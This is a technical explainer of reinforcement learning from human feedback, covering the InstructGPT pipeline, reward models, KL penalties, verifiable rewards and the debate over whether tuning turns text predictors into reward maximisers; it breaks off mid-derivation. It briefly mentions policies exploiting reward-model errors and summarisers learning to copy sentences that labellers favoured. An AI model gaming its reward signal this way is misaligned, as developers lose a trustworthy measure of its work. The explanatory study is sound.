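# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, next-token prediction and the problem of sparse reward

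## How language models are trained first on text and then on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it follows a much longer stage of training in which the model learns to predict human-written text one piece at a time. RLHF then shifts the model's output from what a person would probably have written next towards what a person would probably prefer to read. Researchers disagree about how deeply RLHF changes a model already formed by prediction, and about whether a training signal as scarce as human approval could ever replace prediction. Both disputes depend on details of the training procedure.

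### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019) as the one that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set it out:

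$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and the upright bar means "given". Next-token prediction adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that text people really wrote gets a high probability. In practice training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each token:

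$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In an example with invented numbers, a model predicting the sentence "The kettle is boiling." gives probability 0.05 to "The" as the first token, 0.001 to "kettle" after it, 0.3 to "is", 0.2 to "boiling" and 0.5 to the full stop. The product is 0.0000015 and the loss is 13.4. About half of that loss comes from "kettle", which hardly anyone could have guessed. Each of the five tokens provides its own correction to the parameters, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers.

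That is why the method scales well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), most of them from filtered web pages, with smaller shares from books and Wikipedia. Lambert, a researcher who has worked on several open models, estimates in the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) that current models are often trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

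A model trained only in this way is called a base model, and it can respond oddly to requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a hand-picked example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more writing assignments of the same sort. That is a sensible way to continue a page of exercises, but it doesn't fulfil the request.

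*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two further weaknesses of the loss. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate all the human text in the training set, including bad writing.

### From video games to written answers

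RLHF began outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. One such goal was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its output served as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. On a set of standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Training on Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons and had more mixed results. In all, people gave feedback on under 1% of what the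 system did.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, and the choice has stuck.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later. They showed labellers four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. With 5,000 such judgements they tuned a version of GPT-2 to write in a more positive or more descriptive style, and people preferred the descriptive version's text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 judgements the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the labellers liked that, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

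Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. They note that the model received a reward only for the finished summary.

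Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-3 to make the InstructGPT models, training them on tasks customers requested, such as writing stories, listing ideas, rewriting text and answering questions about code. Their method became the template for the field.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. The training set held 12,725 prompts, about 11,300 of them written by the contractors and the rest sent in by customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This first stage of the RLHF pipeline still uses next-token prediction, with the loss computed over the demonstrated answers, but the text is very small and carefully chosen. At the average answer lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, the demonstrations total roughly half a million tokens.

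For each of 33,207 further prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, most of them sampled from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. Most comparisons had only one judge, to save money.

**The reward model.** A second network turns the pairs into scores. It starts life as a language model of 6 billion parameters, but its last layer gives a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

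$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser). The function $\sigma$ converts any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. A probabilistic model suits the data because two of OpenAI's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

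Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable:

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\big]$$

$D$ is the collection of human comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

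**Reinforcement learning.** Now the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. In this role the language model is called a policy, written $\pi$: something that chooses tokens in order to earn reward. The aim is a high average score,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{prompts}},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the prompt set $D_{\text{prompts}}$ and $y$ is an answer that the policy itself writes to it. The averaging is over the model's own writing, and no human-written answer appears anywhere in the formula.

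How does one improve a model on an average like this? Nobody can differentiate through the choice of a word. The usual way round is the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that gives the fastest increase, $y_t$ is the token in position $t$ of the answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length. The sum on the right is what next-token training would compute if the answer were text to imitate. The policy gradient multiplies this sum by the reward, so it trains the model to imitate its own answers, more strongly where the score was high.

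In practice, the algorithm first subtracts an expected score from each answer's score. If the policy writes two answers to a prompt and they score 1.2 and −0.4, the average is 0.4. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the better answer with a weight of 0.8, and lowers the probability of every token in the worse one with the same weight. In this simple form, a good sentence and a clumsy one in the same answer get the same weight. Working out which tokens contributed to the score is called the credit assignment problem. OpenAI used a more elaborate variant, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected score with another network and limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy.

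**The KL penalty.** Left to itself, this process drifts. Ziegler and colleagues observe that pure optimisation of a sentiment score would lead to incoherent text. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which RLHF started. The charge is in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

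with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model learned its scores. Since the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over tokens, InstructGPT's training could levy the charge token by token, even though the reward came once, at the end.

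InstructGPT's full objective has one more term:

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{text}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The KL divergence here is an average over prompts, and $\beta$, which OpenAI set to 0.02, determines how heavily it is penalized. Without the last term, the objective has an exact optimum, which is a reweighted copy of the reference model. The view of RLHF as a mere update of the text predictor relies on this result. In the last term, $z$ is a passage from $D_{\text{text}}$, the original pretraining text, and $\gamma$ is a weight. This term is the next-token prediction loss with its sign reversed, because the objective is maximized. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in eight passages of pretraining text for every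 sampled answer recovered much of the lost performance. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably, and performance on the two reading-comprehension tests used for the check never fully recovered.

The table compares InstructGPT's data with GPT-3's pretraining text. The figures are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Computation is measured in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day.

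| Stage | Training data | Computing (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens of text | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts with a written answer | 4.9 |
| Reward model | 33,207 prompts with ranked answers | not stated |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts without human labels; 256,000 sampled answers | 60 |

Reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. For every answer that the reward model scored, GPT-3 had already predicted more than a million tokens. Yet the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. Much of the disagreement about RLHF is over whether this result shows a new kind of system or a slight modification of an old one.

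### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, all of InstructGPT's reward came from human comparisons. Developers have since moved much of their reinforcement learning to verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, such as by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. This requires no reward model or human judges. Lambert attributes the method's name to Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, and its popularity to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that works through problems at length before answering.

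The balance shifted quickly between the two recipes. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Tülu 3's developers used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, and finished with a small run of verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek put its large run of verifiable rewards near the start and continued it until the scores stopped improving. It added learned preference rewards in the last stage, as part of a mixture, to polish the model. A run with verifiable rewards for Olmo 3.1, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and Lambert reports that performance was still rising when the developers had to stop.

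As of 2026, several developers add another stage to training. They train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to learn all their skills. Lambert counts nine specialists used for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. He stresses that laboratories are far from unanimous about this approach.

Preference rewards are still used, though much of the feedback that reward models learn from in RLHF now comes from other AI models rather than humans, as Lambert points out. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a typical way of dividing the tasks. Those with a checkable answer go to a verifier. The rest go to a reward model, itself a language model, which writes out its reasoning, compares the answer with a fixed reference answer and gives a verdict. The developers trained this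 reward model on preference pairs and added a second model to catch cases where it reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. In a test over 200 training steps, adding the second model improved results by between 0.5% and 3% on every benchmark.

### Two senses of "replacement"

RLHF normally follows pretraining rather than replacing it. Every system described so far, from the tuned GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1, began as a base model trained to predict text. Someone who says that RLHF replaces next-token prediction may therefore mean either of two different things.

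Late in training, a language model's objective changes from predicting text to earning reward. InstructGPT shows that this change need not be sharp, since its fine-tuning on demonstrations was still prediction and its reinforcement learning kept a prediction term throughout. What kind of thing the model has become afterwards is still an open question.

The other proposal is to use reward in pretraining itself. Human preferences or some other reward would shape the model while it is still learning language and facts, and there might never be a base model trained by prediction alone. The standard pipeline is no evidence for this much stronger proposal, because the policy gradient can only strengthen answers that the policy already writes. In the standard pipeline, it starts from a model that prediction has already taught to write fluently.

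### Three senses of "sparse"

The usual objection to replacing prediction with reward is that reward is sparse. "Sparse" refers to three separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

Label scarcity is a shortage of human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Thirty-three thousand ranked prompts are very few compared with 300 billion tokens. The reward model gets more use out of these judgements because, once trained on them, it can score any number of answers. OpenAI used one to score 256,000 answers without asking its contractors about any of them. These scores are guesses, extrapolated from the comparisons that people made.

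In the stricter sense, sparse reward means that each answer gets only one score. Even if labels were free and unlimited and a person judged every answer, the model would still get one score for several hundred tokens, whereas next-token prediction provides a target for each token. Verifiable rewards are usually sparse in the same way, since a test suite passes or fails the program as a whole.

Reward can also be sparse because nearly all the sampled answers fail. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and the training run samples 16 answers to it. The chance that at least one is right is about 1.6%. Otherwise all 16 score zero, and the scores provide no direction for updating the policy. This problem arises mainly with pass-or-fail checks. A reward model like InstructGPT's largely avoids it because it gives every answer a graded score and can rank even two bad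 answers.

Human judgement can overcome the problem of sparse reward. In the Atari game Enduro, the player drives a racing car and has to overtake others. A standard algorithm that learned from the game's score struggled, because random driving seldom gets past another car. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, labellers tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the system that learned from their choices did better than the one that learned from the score.

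## The view that RLHF turns a text predictor into a reward maximiser

On this view, RLHF changes what kind of system a language model is. A base model estimates which text comes next. After RLHF, the same network uses what it learned about human writing to produce text that is likely to get a high reward.

### The two gradients

Side by side, and with the KL penalty left out, the directions in which the two kinds of training move the parameters are

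$$\text{prediction: }\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{text}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{reward: }\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

with $A(x,y)$ for the answer's score minus the expected score. People wrote the passage $z$, and all of it counts in full. The model wrote the answer $y$, and the weight $A$ depends on how the whole answer turns out. If answers that open with "Certainly" tend to go on to score well, "Certainly" becomes a more likely opening. Next-token prediction makes the word more likely only where people actually wrote it.

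The two rules also come to rest in different places. Suppose that 60% of people end a certain kind of email with "Kind regards" and 40% with "Best wishes". Let the model's probability for "Kind regards" be $p=\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is a number that training can adjust. The average push on $u$ is

$$\text{prediction: } 0.6-p\qquad\qquad\text{reward: } p(1-p)(r_K-r_B)$$

with $r_K$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two phrases. Prediction stops pushing when $p$ reaches 60%, the rate at which people use the phrase. If "Kind regards" scores even slightly higher, reward keeps pushing $p$ upwards at every value short of 100%. A smaller difference in score slows this down without changing where it ends.

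### Collapse under a perfect reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the same thing happens with any number of possible answers. Reinforcement learning maximises an average of scores, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives to the answers. An average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so the best policy gives probability 1 to the top-scoring answer, or splits it among several if they tie.

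Distribution collapse would occur even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of lost fluency and variety from work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code. Errors in the reward model are a separate problem, because the policy can exploit them.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even to someone who only wants the best translation, because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's most probable output is often poor, and that methods which take the whole distribution into account can do much better.

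The KL penalty rules out complete collapse, and Korbak and his co-authors argue that RLHF with the penalty is a form of Bayesian updating. But a weak penalty preserves little variety. If 60% of judges prefer "Kind regards" to "Best wishes", a reward model that fits their choices scores "Kind regards" 0.41 points higher. If the reference model uses the phrases in the same 60:40 ratio and the penalty is set to 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the optimal policy writes "Best wishes" about once in a billion emails. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) contains a general result for two outcomes, which also implies that the optimal policy picks one of two acceptable words nearly every time. A training run that stops early moves toward this policy without reaching it.

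### Simulators and agents

The move away from prediction matters more if prediction produces something unlike an agent. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failed exam shows only that the student doesn't know the subject. Similarly, a base model can continue a story about a smuggler planning a border crossing without having smuggling as a goal of its own. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Two simulacra in one story can have opposite goals, while the model that produces both favours neither.

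Two features of pretraining support this account. When the context leaves the next token open, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match how likely each token is, whereas maximising some quantity would not in itself make a system more random when it was uncertain. Pretraining also never samples the model's own text and evaluates the consequences, so it doesn't train the model to prefer some consequences over others. RLHF, by contrast, samples the model's text and scores the result. The essay contrasts pretraining with reinforcement learning, where the trained policy and the goal-directed agent tend to be the same thing.

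Critics of RLHF value a base model because it can predict how a document is likely to continue and is well calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. RLHF sorts text into better and worse and trains the network to produce the better kind. This training changes the parameters that hold the predictive model, so the critics expect the new agent to be built partly from that model and to make the network worse at prediction.

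They concede that no sharp line separates prediction from action. One could also describe the finished chatbot as a predictor with strange beliefs about which texts are common. Which description is more useful depends on how the model behaves. The critics' description implies that a model should be worse at predicting ordinary text after RLHF.

### Predicting against acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested this on two base models, Llama 2 from Meta and the fully open OLMo. They compared Llama 2 with two models derived from it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with its own RLHF version. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

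$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The sentence about the kettle, with a loss of 13.4 over five tokens, has a perplexity of 14.6.

The nine test collections included three familiar sources of pretraining text (Wikipedia, a large web crawl and scientific papers), as well as BBC news and papers published after the models were built. The other four held instructions and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF models did consistently worse than their base models, surprisingly even on the chatbot conversations, which resemble the material that RLHF prepares a model for.

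To test whether the RLHF models could recover the ability with more training, Li and colleagues trained all the models further on text from each collection, using ordinary next-token prediction. The RLHF models still did worse than the others. The researchers claim only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover, and the test can't show more than that.

They also checked whether RLHF had distorted the probabilities but left their order intact. Their test counted how many wrong words a model ranked above the correct last word of a story passage. The average was 7.6 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 10.0 for its RLHF version. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. But the share of passages in which the model ranked the right word first fell only from 67.6% to 66.5% at the larger size, compared with a fall from 68.4% to 56.7% at the smaller one.

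When the RLHF models continued text they had generated, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, whether the text was their own or a person's. On human-written text, the RLHF models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'. So the RLHF models concentrate probability when they continue their own text, but not on all text.

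Li and colleagues tested the effect on whole answers by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base and RLHF models. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used about the same proportion of distinct short phrases. Even so, on average, 60% of the RLHF answers to a prompt contained the same run of ten tokens, and a quarter shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The researchers aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences and found long phrases, which they call anchor spans, that recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and the end, so answers that diverged in the middle became similar again.

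Li and colleagues think the trade-off may be unavoidable. They argue that a system that writes several hundred coherent tokens must be able to predict what it will write next, whereas a good predictor of arbitrary text has to keep all the uncertainty of human writing. They tested only a few model families, with one training run of each.

### Tests on newer models

Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares models of the same generation and reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 points for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and by almost 3 for a version of OLMo tuned on preference pairs. The results varied by type of text. Although Llama 2 Chat was worse on average, it was the better predictor on 17 of the 26 features on which it and Llama 2 differed clearly, including many related to narrative style and web markup.

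Perplexity may also be a poor measure of chat models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six base models with their chat versions on economics text, using the rank of the correct term. The base models generally did better, though the chat versions of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B lost little or even improved. Perplexity agreed well with another measure of quality for the base models but was unreliable for the chat versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how accurately models represent the real distribution of things in a population. All the models did poorly, but the tuned models mostly equalled or beat their base models, with some exceptions for DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

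Some of the best evidence on recent models concerns predictions of human behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured how much probability models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families gave to each participant's responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations.

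Overconfidence can't fully explain why a tuned model does badly at predicting people. Because people are inconsistent, an overconfident model would predict them badly, but its most probable response should still match the human response as often as before tuning. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still won easily when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, which answers the objection that the tuned model was recommending moves instead of predicting them.

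In single-round games the result reversed, and the tuned models won by about four to one. Their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models also won by about two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to act, and away from the grudges and favours that build up over several rounds. This is consistent with training on human approval. Tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the models' forecasting in general, since they forecast some behaviour better.

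### Lost variety and false confidence

Most studies of newer models find that answers become more alike. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced variety in most of its tests on Llama and Qwen models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning, and more so when the training samples had high rewards. As the reward rose, the answers grew more similar in meaning and style.

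Calibration also suffers, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes to the objective. A model trained to put nearly all its probability on the preferred option will look confident whether or not it is right, so its probabilities no longer indicate when to trust it. Shapira and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which calibration deteriorated during tuning.

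*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests which stage of tuning is responsible for the loss of diversity. It could do so because the developers of Olmo 3 published a copy of the model from every stage. All the versions start from one base model with 7 billion parameters. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

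For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in this diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
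| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

These figures count against the view that reward causes the collapse. In both full versions, supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, reduced diversity the most. RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, the condition under which the theory predicts collapse, yet it kept nearly all its diversity. One reason may be that the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same problems, however, reinforcement learning did reduce the Instruct version's diversity, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Since these rewards came from automatic checks, DPO is the stage closest to human feedback, and it accounted for more than a third of the diversity Instruct lost.

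Some of the lost variety was harmless because it consisted of different wrong answers. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. Less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on a programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, where variety matters, the number of effectively different stories per 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

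### Repairing the losses

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to repair losses of this kind, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. RLHF had hurt the model's performance on reading comprehension, translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. With the mixing, each update combined the two gradients compared above.

Labellers' preferences hardly changed with the mixed version, which suggests that it lost very little reward. At the larger sizes, it did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. One network could therefore recover much of its performance on the old tasks and still satisfy the labellers. This is evidence against a steep trade-off between predicting and acting, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, because these benchmarks test particular skills, whereas Li and colleagues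 measured the prediction of arbitrary text. A network trained on both signals might also behave as a predictor when it reads a web page and as a policy when it reads a request.

### From worse prediction to a goal

The measurements support the claim that tuned models predict many kinds of human text and behaviour less well, but that alone doesn't show that the models pursue reward. Adding random noise to a base model's parameters would also raise its perplexity without giving it a goal, and a few weeks of further training only on tax law may well do the same.

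Supervised fine-tuning, which is also a form of next-token prediction, is the obvious alternative cause. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that small, curated datasets lead a model to overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones. InstructGPT's fine-tuned models began to predict unseen demonstrations less well after one pass through the data. OpenAI accepted this and made 16 passes before any reinforcement learning, because the later passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

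The comparisons by Li and colleagues can't separate these causes, because Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 had both been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and the study measured only the finished models. The experiments on human behaviour have the same limitation. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on choices people made in psychology experiments, and it predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations. Late training can therefore improve or harm prediction, depending on what it trains the model to produce.

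Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that Olmo 3's narrowness may still be a product of reward, passed on by imitation. The Think version's fine-tuning data came from two other AI models, and one of them, DeepSeek R1, owed much of its behaviour to reinforcement learning. But if a model can acquire the habits of a reward maximiser purely by predicting its text, it is hard to say what the word "maximiser" adds. *Simulators* raises the same problem and leaves open whether a model trained only to predict text written by a reward-maximising agent would still differ from that agent.

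Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in what it means to maximise reward. RLHF maximises reward in the sense that its updates make high-scoring text more likely. The gradient establishes this, but not whether the trained network itself works out what would score well and chooses its words accordingly. Reading the output does not settle the question either, because an opening would look the same whether training had strengthened it thousands of times or the network had chosen it in order to please.

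The anchor spans are the most suggestive evidence of something like planning. Li and colleagues also used each model's internal state to predict the next few tokens of its own text, and their predictions were more accurate for the RLHF model than for the base model. They describe this as thinking ahead, but note that the RLHF model's text is easier to predict anyway. A memorised outline would produce the same result. To tell an outline from a goal, one would have to block the model's usual wording and test whether it still achieves a high score some other way.

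## The view that RLHF only updates the text predictor

Korbak and colleagues don't share the conclusion of RLHF's critics, though their account of distribution collapse helps the critics' case. They argue that a model trained with a KL penalty is still a text predictor, and that the reward serves as evidence that shifts its predictions. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats the base model as a Bayesian prior, meaning the probabilities one starts with before seeing evidence. Tuning then conditions this prior on evidence about what people prefer.

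### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Without InstructGPT's extra pretraining term, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where both sums run over every possible answer $y$. Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

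The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting $Z\pi^*(y)$ in place of the denominator gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can change the divergence but not $Z$, which depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy, and any gain in penalised reward brings $\pi$ closer to it. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof.

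The result has the same form as Bayes' rule for the probability of an answer, given that the answer is good:

$$P(y\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

The reference model provides $P(y)$, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ corresponds to $P(\text{good}\mid y)$, and $Z$ corresponds to $P(\text{good})$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, Korbak and colleagues assume that no reward is above zero. This doesn't restrict the result if the rewards have an upper bound, because subtracting a constant from all of them changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ is then exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

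### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.7\times1=0.70$, $0.2\times2.72=0.54$ and $0.1\times7.39=0.74$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.98, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The table shows the optimum for other values of $\beta$.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
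|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $\beta=10$ | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

With $\beta=1$, the optimum scores 0.68 after the penalty. The unchanged reference model would score 0.40, and always answering C would score −0.30, because the penalty for never giving the other two answers is larger than the reward.

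Comparing two answers removes $Z$ and shows how the update works:
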